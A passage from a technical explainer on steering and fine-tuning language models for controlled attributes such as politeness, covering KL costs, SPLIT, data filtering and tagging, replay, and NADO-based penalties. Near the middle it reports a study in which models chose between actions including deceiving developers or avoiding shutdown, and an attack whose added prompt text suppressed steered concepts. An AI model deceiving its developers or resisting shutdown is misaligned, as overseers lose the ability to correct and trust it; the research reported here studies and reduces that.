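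GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so a current model is unlikely to fail this badly, but the arithmetic is the same at any size. If the base model gave a sentence a probability of one in a million, a model that always outputs that sentence has moved 13.8 nats from the base model, however small the minimum was. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning moves a model much further in KL than the simpler method of drawing several outputs and keeping the best one.

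### Shared weights and shared words

Fine-tuning can miss its target on the training prompts, and it can also affect prompts that need no change, such as a question about French grammar that never draws an abusive reply. Training the model to avoid abuse changes weights that it also uses to process French, so its answer to that question may change too.

Suppose training adds a correction ΔW to one layer's weight matrix W. The layer's output for an input h changes from Wh to Wh + ΔWh, so it stays the same only if ΔWh = 0. The simplest correction measures how much of one pattern v the input contains and adds a proportional amount of another pattern u. Any input that contains some of v, such as the representation of a French sentence, will then get some of u. The effect may be too small to matter, or it may accumulate over dozens of layers.

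A constraint on replies to angry customers does not prevent this. The two tasks may even require opposite changes to the same weights. A small KL divergence on the training prompts also does not guarantee small changes on other prompts.

Neither of these problems would arise if the company could install the closest compliant distribution directly, but overlap between the attribute and useful content would still be a problem. A medical answer and a crude joke can share many words. Suppose the base model answers a question about a urological symptom helpfully 80% of the time and vaguely 20% of the time. The oracle often rejects answers with anatomical terms, so it fails 60% of the helpful answers and 10% of the vague ones. Half of all answers pass. Restricting the model to passing answers raises the share of vague answers from 20% to 36%, even though this is the smallest change that makes every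 answer compliant.

A better oracle would fix this example, since the helpful answers are not actually crude. Other conflicts would remain even with a perfect oracle. If the company wants its model never to explain how to disable a safety catch, no training method can keep the model as useful to a technician who has a good reason to ask.

Because of overlap, stricter thresholds also reduce utility. A toxicity classifier that rejects anything scoring above 0.1 catches more marginal insults than one that rejects anything above 0.5, but it also rejects more medical advice. Lowering the threshold and raising δ are separate decisions, though people may call both stronger control.

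### One formula for weights and steering

All of this leads one to expect that utility falls as control gets stronger, but it does not say how quickly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the fall by turning up the strength of several interventions step by step. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who tested detoxification on African American English.)

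They begin by writing fine-tuning and activation steering in the same form. A layer of the network takes an input h, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. An intervention changes either or both:

output = (W + m ΔW) h + (b + m Δb)

The multiplier m is the control strength. At m = 0 the base model is unchanged, at m = 1 the intervention has its trained size, and a negative m pushes the attribute the other way. The three kinds of intervention differ in what they add to the layer's output:

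| Intervention | Added to the output | Trained numbers, for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer |
|---|---|---|
| Local weight update | m (ΔW h + Δb) | 16.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 8 | m (B A h) | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | m Δb | 4,096 |

The LoRA correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A steering vector is the same for every input, while the other two additions depend on h.

The algebra is correct, but it makes the methods look more alike than they are in practice. Training for longer or doubling a penalty weight produces a different ΔW from multiplying a finished update by two. The experiments also changed only one layer of each model (layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct), whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers together.

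### Preference and utility as log-odds

Xu and colleagues compared the interventions using measures of control and utility that did not depend on grading generated text. They used pairs of written answers to the same question, one showing the attribute and the other its opposite. For a restaurant review, one answer might praise the food and the other complain about it. They then calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer, P₊ and P₋.

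Their measure of control, which they call preference, is ln(P₊/P₋). If the model is twice as likely to write the praise as the complaint, it is ln 2, or 0.69. Their measure of utility is the log-odds of the sum:

utility = ln( (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) )

A competent model should give high probability to a sensible review, whether positive or negative, while a damaged one should spread its probability over nonsense. Xu and colleagues assume that preference and competence are independent, so P₊, the probability of a sensible positive review, is the probability of doing the task properly times the probability of choosing praise.

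Any two positive numbers have a sum and a ratio, so the arithmetic always works. But interpreting the sum as competence at the task is an assumption. The sum is the probability of producing one of two exact texts, so every other good review counts as a failure.

Suppose the base model gives the praise a probability of 2 in a billion and the complaint 1 in a billion, which are normal values for whole sentences. Steering makes the model enthusiastic, but it now favors slightly different wording, so the probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.01 in a billion. Preference rises from 0.69 to 3.69. Measured utility falls by 2.0, a sevenfold drop in the odds, even though all the reviews the model now writes may be excellent.

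The opposite error is also possible, because SFT on the praising answers raises P₊ directly and so can increase measured utility without making the model better at anything else. When the two answers differ in length, Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average probability per token instead. These averages can add up to more than 1 across the two answers, in which case log-odds do not exist.

The independence assumption is most plausible for an attribute such as the sentiment of a review, because a positive review and a negative one can do the task equally well. It does not hold for refusal, because refusing a harmless question is itself a failure at the task.

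### What happened as the strength rose

Xu and colleagues used three datasets: a classification test for psychopathic tendencies, a set of open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They trained each kind of intervention with SFT and with RePS, an earlier objective based on preferences between answers. They also tested DiffMean, a steering vector that needs no training.

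The curves had similar shapes for all the interventions. Preference rose roughly linearly for small m, then levelled off. Utility was highest close to m = 0, fell as m moved away in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. In some cases, a small intervention raised utility slightly above the base model's.

The first part of the push therefore adds the most preference for the least loss of measured utility. This fits Wolf and colleagues' result that, for short steering vectors, gains grow with the vector's length and damage grows with the square of that length.

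It also suggests why a stricter δ reduces utility more. Raising a pass rate from 0.77 to 0.90 requires a log-odds shift of 0.99, while raising it from 0.77 to 0.99 requires a shift of 3.39. If pass rates respond to steering as preference does, and the response stays linear, the stricter target needs steering 3.4 times as strong. Because damage grows with the square of steering strength, this causes about 12 times the damage. Once the preference curve bends, the target requires even stronger steering, and no amount of steering can reach a target above the plateau.

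### Does steering push the model off the map?

Xu and colleagues explain the curves geometrically. They suppose that in ordinary use, a model's activations stay on or near a manifold, a thin, curved region of the space of possible activations. The later layers have learned to process activations from that region. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so steering far enough takes it off the manifold, where the later layers cannot process it reliably.

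They represent this with a validity factor D(m), which is 1 when the later layers can fully use the activation and falls towards 0 as the push takes it further away. For positive m,

D(m) = ( 1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊ )^(−p₊)

Here m₊ is the point where the line meets the region, L₊ sets how large a push has to be before it does damage, and p₊ sets how fast the damage grows. Negative values of m have their own three parameters. Preference is a linear function of m multiplied by D(m), plus a constant. Utility is a fixed baseline multiplied by its own version of D(m), plus a constant.

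Suppose m₊ is 0, L₊ is 100 and p₊ is 1, and the gain in preference is m × D(m), where D(m) is validity. At m = 5, validity is 0.8 and the gain is 4. At m = 10, validity is 0.5 and the gain is only 5. At m = 20, validity is 0.2 and the gain is 4 again, so raising the strength from 10 to 20 lowers both control and utility.

The formulas fit the data closely. Xu and colleagues report R² values above 0.95 in most settings for both models, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the data's average. The lowest value was 0.83, for preference on the psychopathy data with LoRA and RePS on Gemma.

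A good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the formulas have many adjustable parameters. The preference formula has nine and the utility formula has eight, or one fewer each if the halves for positive and negative m have to meet at zero, which is a lot for a smooth curve with one or two bends. Preference eventually levels off if p₊ is one half, comes back down if it is larger, and keeps rising if it is smaller, so the preference formula could have fitted several quite different outcomes.

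A harder test is to fit the curve on one set of questions and use it to predict results on another. Utility curves usually predicted these well, except for some of the local weight updates on Qwen. Preference curves often predicted poorly on AxBench, where seven of the 14 combinations of model and method had a negative R², meaning the average of the test data would have been a better prediction. The lowest R² was −12.03, for a local weight update on Qwen, and none was above 0.80.

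Xu and colleagues conclude that the curves generalise well overall, but this overstates the AxBench results. Some of the failures may be noise, since there were only eight test questions per concept. Still, a developer could not safely fit a preference curve on one batch of prompts and use it to choose m for another.

The fit also does not show that activations leave a region the later layers can process correctly, because the formula infers D(m) from the outputs and does not measure where the activations are. Other mechanisms, such as rescaling, could produce similar curves. Both models rescale their activations to a standard size between layers. Once a steering vector is much larger than the activation it modifies, enlarging it further changes almost nothing after rescaling, so both curves would level off. Utility would already have fallen, because the vector would have drowned out the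 information about the prompt.

The slight rise in utility near m = 0 is also hard to reconcile with the explanation, since unmodified activations are supposed to be in the region already. Xu and colleagues suggest that these activations may lie slightly outside it. A simpler reason for the rise would be that training raised the probability of the two test answers.

A more direct experiment would push activations the same distance in two directions, one that stays within the region of ordinary activations and one that leaves it. If the explanation is right, the second push should reduce utility much more.

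### SPLIT

Xu and colleagues used their two measures to design a training loss, SPLIT, which works for all three kinds of intervention. Let L₊ and L₋ now stand for the model's losses on the two answers, −ln P₊ and −ln P₋. The loss to minimise is

λ₊ L₊ + λ₋ L₋ + γ × max( 0, θ − (L₋ − L₊) )

The first two terms raise the probability of both answers, which is how the paper defines utility. The last term raises preference, L₋ − L₊, until preference reaches the margin θ. With θ = 3, for example, the term switches off once the wanted answer is about 20 times as likely as the unwanted one.

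Suppose λ₊ and λ₋ are both 1 and γ is 2. Below the margin, the loss is 3L₊ − L₋ plus a constant, so training makes the wanted answer more likely and the unwanted one less likely. Above the margin, the loss is L₊ + L₋, so training makes both more likely. A company using SPLIT against abuse would therefore train its model part of the time to predict insults better, relying on the margin to keep them from becoming too likely relative to polite replies. It would also need a matched pair of replies for every prompt.

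On AxBench, an OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, graded the outputs from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Xu and colleagues combined the three grades with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. Grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.0. Without any intervention, the two models scored 0.495 and 0.471. With interventions the scores were:

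| Model and intervention | SFT | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, local weights | 1.454 | 1.636 | 1.623 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 1.519 | 1.653 | 1.641 |
| Gemma, steering vector | 1.449 | 1.555 | 1.648 |
| Qwen, local weights | 1.129 | 1.416 | 1.433 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 1.318 | 1.401 | 1.636 |
| Qwen, steering vector | 1.580 | 1.641 | 1.650 |

SPLIT beat SFT in all six cases and RePS in four. RePS did better with local weights and LoRA on Gemma. SPLIT had the highest concept grade in all six cases and the highest score on the power-seeking questions. On the psychopathy test, most of the trained methods scored between 96% and 100%, so the test does little to distinguish them.

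Most of the differences between SPLIT and RePS are small. There were 80 test questions for the ten concepts, so one extra point on one answer raises an average grade by 0.0125. SPLIT led RePS in concept grade by exactly this amount with local weights on Qwen, and RePS's two leads in the harmonic mean were about as small. SPLIT's 0.235 lead with LoRA on Qwen is much harder to attribute to chance, and its 0.093 lead with a steering vector on Gemma is at least suggestive of a real difference.

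Xu and colleagues compared the methods at preset multipliers, which makes the two Gemma cases hard to interpret. In both, SPLIT had a higher concept grade and a slightly lower harmonic mean than RePS. SPLIT's loss could be better but have been run at too high a strength, or it could be no better than RePS's. Comparing the two methods at equal concept grades would show which is true. The grades also cover only the steered answers, so they don't measure whether the company's model can still write code or French.

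## Choosing, tagging and mixing the training data

SPLIT changes the training loss. The company could instead keep ordinary SFT and change the examples. It could remove the abusive exchanges, rewrite them, or label them so that the model learns to tell them from the rest. It could also add general text to preserve the model's French and coding abilities.

### Removing examples

Filtering the training set with an oracle takes little compute because it happens only once. A classifier with 100 million parameters needs about 0.2 billion operations per token, while training a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 42 billion. Filtering therefore adds about 0.5% to the compute for one training pass over the data.

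SFT gives the weak control described earlier because its loss covers only prompts in the training set. The loss is the same whether the model would answer any other prompt politely or with an insult. Training may still change that answer, but only as a side effect of changing shared weights.

A careless filter also deletes the most important prompts, such as messages from abusive customers. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 100,000 support conversations involve an abusive customer, and staff were abusive in return in 400 of them. A filter that scores whole conversations flags all 2,000, while one that scores only the staff replies deletes the 400 and keeps 1,600 examples of staff staying polite.

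An early response to this weakness was to train a finished model further on selected text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 non-toxic documents from a web corpus. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups this approach with *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2022). It describes such second-stage training as effective against toxicity but often harmful to the model's other abilities.

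Some developers now combine data filtering with safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the model's pretraining data. They then trained a separate safety model with SFT and reinforcement learning, and used it as one of two teachers for the final model.

### Can toxic pretraining text help?

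Filtering pretraining data may make later control harder. Li and colleagues note that a network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts share directions. They argue that a concept that rarely appears in the training data overlaps more with unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from it disturbs them too.

To test this, they trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus. They added text from 4chan, a forum with a great deal of abuse, until it made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text as a measure of utility:

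| Pretraining data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both tests, with almost the same loss. The advantage is less consistent under heavier steering. In the last two rows, where the losses are close, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

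The benefit also depended on the method of control. With 10% toxic data, the ToxiGen score after SFT fell only from 39.3 to 37.6. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it fell from 38.9 to 27.5.

Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic pretraining data. That claim is too strong, because they tested only small models and one extreme source of toxic data. The result also does not support leaving abusive staff replies in the company's fine-tuning set, where the model would learn to imitate them.

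### Rewriting examples

Rewriting a bad example keeps useful information that a filter would discard. If an employee told a hostile customer, "Hold the reset button for ten seconds, you idiot", another model can delete the insult and keep the instruction. The company can then train its model on a polite reply to a hostile customer.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) scored 600,000 samples of web text for harm and used the scored samples to set the thresholds of its filters. It then generated new versions of harmful documents that explain why the content is harmful, to keep historical and scientific facts in the cleaned data.

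A rewriter of the same size as the trained model needs about 2N operations to read each token and 2N to write its replacement. The total of 4N is two-thirds of the 6N operations per token in one training pass. The company would rewrite only the 400 abusive replies, which would take very little compute, but rewriting a pretraining corpus can take a lot.

The main risk is that the rewriter changes the content along with the style. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to write replies that expressed an assigned concept without changing the correct answer. For questions with a checkable answer, 14.6% of the replies contradicted a plain reply to the same question. Some of the plain replies may have been wrong, but a company rewriting technical support answers could not ignore an error rate of roughly that size. The median reply also grew from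 338 characters to 1,167, so a model trained on these replies would learn to be wordy.

Developers can reuse good replacement text across models. *UniDetox* (2025) generated detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL once and used it on three other models with 6.7 to 7 billion parameters. It reduced toxicity more than the competing methods on all three, without new settings for each model. Text sampled directly from GPT-2 XL also made the other models less toxic, so the special procedure for generating the text may not account for all of the reduction.

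### Tagging examples

Tagging keeps every example and adds a label. The company could put "polite" or "abusive" before each staff reply during training, then have its software insert "polite" before each reply the model writes.

If a model learned the tagged data perfectly, the tag "polite" would make it produce only replies that pass the oracle, in the same proportions as in the data. This is the closest compliant distribution described earlier, except that the starting point is the data instead of the base model. A filter that scored only replies would leave the same distribution on any prompt with at least one passing reply. But tagging also lets the model learn from replies that fail, and one training run can cover many attributes.

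Labelling errors limit how well tags can control an attribute. The earlier classifier catches 90% of abusive replies and wrongly flags 1% of polite ones. If 10% of replies are abusive, then 1.1% of those tagged "polite" are abusive, and a model that learns this data perfectly will reproduce that rate when given the "polite" tag.

Tags in ordinary text have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested two versions from 2023 that put a toxicity score or a short description before each passage in the pretraining data. On ToxiGen, these cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts, they cut it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. Both also raised the loss on web text by at least 0.11.

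Text in the prompt can also compete with the tag. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. When no label says which source applies, the model has to infer it:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

A few Reddit-like sentences raise the probability the model assigns to "Reddit" as the source of the text, which makes it more likely to write in that style. A customer's insults could likewise make a company's model write as if it were in an online argument.

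### A separate channel for the tags

Castillo and colleagues therefore built Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its tags through a separate network. The main network can read from this separate network but cannot write to it, so a customer's words do not change the tags the operator set.

They made the tags automatically:

1. They cut the pretraining documents into segments of 128 tokens and ran each one through Gemma 3 4B, a Google model.
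2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, identified what each segment was about.
3. They discarded unreliable features and grouped similar ones, which reduced 65,536 features to 844 tags.
4. During training, Mancelle received some tags that applied to the coming segment and some that did not. In 15% of cases the researchers spliced in a segment from elsewhere, so that the tags predicted the text better than the context did.

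Mancelle also learned to predict the tags for its next segment, which lets it generate text without outside control. The operator steers it by blending those predictions with tags for the desired concept.

The researchers tested it on 100 concepts from AxBench, with a language model grading replies from 0 to 2. They compared it with Pythia-2.8B, an older model that they had instruction-tuned themselves, and with Qwen2.5-3B, which its developers trained on over 20 times as much text:

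| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, tag channel | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Pythia, prompt only | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, one LoRA per concept | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, SFT with concept in prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, SFT with tags in prompt | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

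The steering vector results are for the strength that gave the highest concept grade, but that strength made the output unreadable. At the lowest strength, the output was still readable, though its concept grade was only 0.50.

Mancelle beat every method that did not change Pythia's original training, but SFT with the concept in the prompt beat Mancelle on all three grades. Castillo and colleagues say the comparison favours SFT because it received the same kind of instruction in training and in the test. A company could also train a model with the kind of instruction it plans to use, so these grades do not justify the more expensive pretraining.

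The argument for the separate channel is that it resists attack. The researchers trained a second model to write additions to the prompt that would make the concept disappear. These additions suppressed 21 of 47 concepts in the fine-tuned Pythia and 2 of 37 in Mancelle. A simpler search for hostile prompts did less damage, and under that attack the fine-tuned Pythia kept a higher concept grade than Mancelle, 1.41 against 1.23.

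Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the instruction-tuned Pythia. The researchers attribute the lower score to the training data, which they repeated nearly ten times. Most of the concepts were topics, such as electrical circuits, so the test does not show how well the channel would suppress abuse.

### Who pays for changes to pretraining

Labelling took only 5–10% of the compute for Mancelle because the researchers reused the labelled text many times. They estimate that labelling enough text to train without repeating any would have taken around half as much compute as pretraining. The model's developer has to do the labelling only once, and everyone who builds on the model benefits.

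Suppose pretraining takes 20,000 GPU-hours and labelling adds 10,000. If each customer would otherwise use 50 GPU-hours on control, labelling saves compute overall once there are more than 200 customers. It is not worthwhile for a company that needs only one polite support model. The customers also have to want attributes that the tags can express, which is one reason Castillo and colleagues used 844 tags rather than a handful.

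Adding examples of good behaviour to pretraining takes fewer resources than labelling everything. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, using about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours for each. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. Each model then had to choose between two actions, one of which involved misconduct such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

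The ordinary model chose misconduct 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding the synthetic documents without filtering reduced it to 9%. The researchers had written thousands of documents around each of these questions, so a second set of questions with no matching documents provides better evidence. On that set, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%. Adding good examples reduced misconduct more than removing bad ones on both sets. However, choosing between two written options is a much easier test than behaving well over a long task.

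The effect persisted after later training. When both models had gone through the same SFT and DPO and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose misconduct 34% of the time and the model with added documents 9%. The model with added documents averaged 45% on seven ability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of that gap may be chance.

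A developer may not have to pretrain a model from scratch to get most of this benefit. In another version, the researchers trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents. After SFT and DPO, it chose misconduct 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. If compute scales with the number of tokens, the extra training took about 36 H100-hours, which a company with an open base model could afford. That figure excludes writing the documents.

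### Mixing in general data

The other half of those billion tokens came from the model's earlier training data. Repeating old data, called replay, is meant to protect existing abilities and does not control the attribute.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain the need for it using a model with only two modes, or kinds of output. The old mode might be everything the company's model could write before, and the new mode might be its support replies. The model produces old outputs with probability β and new ones with probability 1 − β.

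In the simplest case, the two modes have no outputs in common, and the model already represents each one perfectly. SFT on new data alone then minimises

KL(new ‖ model) = −ln(1 − β)

This is 0.69 when β is 0.5 and 0.11 when β is 0.1, and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when β is zero. The old mode disappears even though the model had learned it perfectly, because any probability assigned to old outputs is unavailable for the new ones.

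Now let a fraction λ of the training data come from the old mode. The loss becomes

λ ln(λ/β) + (1 − λ) ln( (1 − λ)/(1 − β) )

which is the KL divergence between two distributions with two outcomes each, and is zero only when β = λ. Replay of 20% therefore preserves a weight of exactly 20% for the old mode. Real training usually stops before reaching either limit.

Experiments suggest that very little replay is enough, although the preceding point, taken literally, suggests that it has to make up a large share of the data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including emails, code and mathematics. They replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training mixture with pretraining data and measured how much the loss on pretraining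 text rose. They report that 1% largely prevents forgetting, with almost no effect on how well the model learns the new text.

Their 1,500 runs fit the formula

forgetting = A × Dᵇ / ( (1 + Bp) × N )ᵃ + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the fraction of replayed data. The other constants depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model, and replay has the same effect as making the model larger. For code, B is 1,512, so 1% replay is equivalent to multiplying the number of parameters by 16.

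With the fitted constants, 1% replay removes about 82% of the first term for code, 96% for mathematics problems and 51% for Wikipedia. The second term, E, is about 0.05 nats per token of forgetting that remains however much old data is mixed in. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining.

The two results are compatible because a real model can infer from the text so far which mode it is in. In the two-mode model, a weight of 1% on the old mode raises the loss on an old text by at most −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Spread over the 1,024-token sequences that Bethune and colleagues used, this is at most 0.0045 nats per token. For example, once a customer has written a sentence in French, it hardly matters how rare French was in the fine-tuning data. Most of the forgetting they measured therefore probably comes from damage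 to the old mode itself through shared weights, which the simplest two-mode case leaves out.

The company should treat 1% as a starting point. Its model is probably larger than any in these experiments, and loss on web text does not measure whether the model still follows instructions. The company may also lack the original training data, since many developers release a model's weights without it.

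### Replaying the model's own answers

If data for replay is missing, the model can generate its own examples. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in sequence. Before each new task, the current model answered prompts from the earlier ones. The researchers scored the answers, kept the best, and mixed them into the next round of ordinary SFT. This adds one round of sampling per task and doesn't require running a second model during training.

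Forgetting was measured as the change in accuracy on each earlier task from just after the model learned it to the end of training. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by an average of 13.93 points without replay and 4.27 points when standard answers were replayed at 1% of the new task's data. Replaying the model's own answers reduced the drop to 2.29 points at 1% and 0.65 points at 10%. At 1%, the model's own answers also gave higher final accuracy across all tasks than standard answers (65.5% versus 62.6%), but lower accuracy on science questions (86.6% versus 93.4%). Two other models showed the same pattern.

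Part of the benefit probably arises because the model already assigns these answers a high probability, so learning them again changes its weights less. But selection also mattered, since replaying the model's low-scoring answers caused more forgetting than ordinary replay. The low-scoring answers came from the same model, so the source of the answers cannot explain the benefit alone, although Chen and colleagues take this result as proof that the source produces it.

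A version without task labels, which kept the answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, did about as well, with −2.08 points of forgetting and 65.1% accuracy. The company should be wary of using it on messages from angry customers, because a probable answer can still be abusive. It could use this version to preserve the model's French and coding abilities, and pass any replayed support replies through its oracle first.

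## Adding a penalty for violations to the training loss

Selecting, rewriting and replaying examples do not change the training loss, so the loss does not directly penalise the company's model for abusive replies. Meng and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the model's outputs become more likely to fail the oracle. The company could then train on all of its support conversations, including abusive ones, and rely on the penalty to keep abuse out of the model's replies.

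### The distance to the nearest acceptable distribution

The method adapts posterior regularisation, which Ganchev and colleagues described in 2010. Posterior regularisation fits a model to data and also penalises its distance from a set of distributions that obey stated rules. Here the set, called Q or the feasible set, contains every distribution over replies that has a pass rate of at least δ on every prompt. For a training reply y, the loss for a model p is

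loss = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) + λ × KL(p ‖ Q)

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. KL(p ‖ Q) is the smallest KL divergence from p to any distribution in Q, and is zero if the model meets the constraint. The weight λ is the control strength.

Meng and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they write this loss out token by token, as does the lead author's dissertation, *Constrained Inference and Decoding for Controlling Natural Language Processing Models* (Meng, 2024). Minimising the printed formula would make the training text less likely. Meng and colleagues define the first term elsewhere as a cross-entropy loss, so that term should have a minus sign.

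The nearest distribution in Q, derived earlier, scales the probabilities of passing outputs up and those of failing outputs down until the pass rate reaches δ. Meng and colleagues find it by minimising KL(q ‖ p), but their loss uses KL(p ‖ q) because training was usually unstable when the distribution being trained came second. Both orders give the same nearest distribution for any δ below 1.

The order matters more at δ = 1, the setting in all their experiments, because the nearest distribution then gives failing outputs zero probability. KL(p ‖ q) is therefore infinite for any model that could still produce a failing output. In practice the penalty stays finite because a neural network estimates the pass rates, and its estimates do not reach exactly zero.

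### Predicting the verdict from a partial reply

To apply the penalty at each token, the trainer needs the probability R that the model will finish a partial reply acceptably. Computing R exactly is infeasible because a partial reply has too many possible endings.

In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a second, smaller network to estimate R. They called it a neurally-decomposed oracle (NADO) because it breaks down a judgment of a whole output into guidance for each token.

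To train NADO, the language model writes a batch of replies and the oracle labels each one 0 or 1. Every partial version of a reply gets the same label as the finished reply, so the oracle only has to judge finished replies. Suppose 100 sampled replies begin "You are a" and 60 of them pass. NADO then trains on that opening with the label 1 sixty times and the label 0 forty times, and its cross-entropy loss is lowest when it predicts 0.6.

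The 2024 method can also train NADO on existing text, weighting each example by the probability the current model gives it. This avoids generating text, but the weights can be very uneven. If the log-probabilities of two 32-token replies differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, the more probable one counts about 25 times as much as the other. Meng and colleagues used sampled text in their detoxification and classification experiments.

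NADO's estimates should also agree with each other. The value of R for a partial reply must equal the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probability of choosing that token. Under a bound that Meng and colleagues proved in 2022, estimates that are all within a factor of 1.1 of the truth could still give a distribution over 32-token outputs that is up to 6.3 nats from the ideal one. If the estimates also agree with each other, the limit is 0.19 nats for outputs of any length. Meng and colleagues therefore added a term to NADO's training loss that penalises disagreement, but the loss printed in the 2024 paper does not include it.

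### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the company's model is replying to a furious customer and has written "You are". Only three next tokens are possible:

| Next token | Model's probability, p | Estimated chance of passing, R | p × R | Reference probability, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.671 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.247 |
| being | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.082 |

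With δ at 1, the reference probability is p × R divided by that column's total, 0.73, which is the chance that a reply beginning "You are" will pass. Although "being" is harmless, it loses more than half its probability because 70% of the replies that continue with it fail.

The KL divergence from the model's probabilities to the reference is 0.089 nats. With λ = 10, the value used in one experiment, the penalty would add 0.89 to the loss at this position. If the training text continues with "right", the SFT loss there is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, so the penalty is slightly larger than the SFT loss.

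For δ below 1, the formula multiplies p by

(δ − R₀) × R + (1 − δ) × R₀

instead of by R, where R₀ is the chance of passing before the model has written anything. With δ = 0.9 and R₀ = 0.8, "being" ends up with a probability of 0.144 instead of 0.082.

The 2022 version of NADO generates text directly from q and never changes the language model. It therefore runs two networks for every token, which takes up to twice as long as running the language model alone. The 2024 method trains the language model towards q, so the company could discard NADO after training and generate replies with no extra computation.

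### Why the reference has to move

The training text and the penalty can conflict. Suppose 10% of staff replies to furious customers are abusive, and the model initially produces abuse at the same rate. NADO gives abusive replies a 1% chance of passing and polite replies a 100% chance, so the reference distribution has an abuse rate of 0.11%.

Training against this fixed reference leaves the model's abuse rate above 0.11%. If we treat each reply as a single choice between polite and abusive, the loss with λ = 10 is lowest at an abuse rate of 0.6%. The pull towards the reference weakens as the model approaches it, while the training text keeps pulling the rate towards 10%.

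Meng and colleagues therefore recalculate the reference as the model changes. In the same example, the reference's odds of abuse are always one hundredth of the current model's, so the pull does not weaken and the abuse rate settles at 0.2%. With λ = 1, the abuse rate would be 2.5% with a fixed reference and 1.8% with a recalculated one.

Each round has three stages:

1. The current language model writes replies, and the oracle labels them.
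2. NADO trains on the labelled replies, starting from its weights in the previous round.
3. The language model trains on the combined loss, using the new reference.

The detoxification experiment had five rounds, each with a fifth of its 50,000 prompts.

NADO becomes harder to train as it succeeds, because there are fewer failures to learn from. A sample of 32 replies has a 97% chance of including at least one abusive reply if 10% of replies are abusive, but only a 6% chance if 0.2% are.

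*DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that NADO's training signal also fades when almost no samples pass. If passing texts were as rare as the "amazing" texts in the experiment by Kim and colleagues (one in 435), a set of 200 samples would have a 63% chance of containing none. The 2022 NADO paper addressed this by sampling from a partly trained, controlled version of the model, which passes more often, and reweighting the samples to correct for the change.

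### Separate penalties for separate kinds of text

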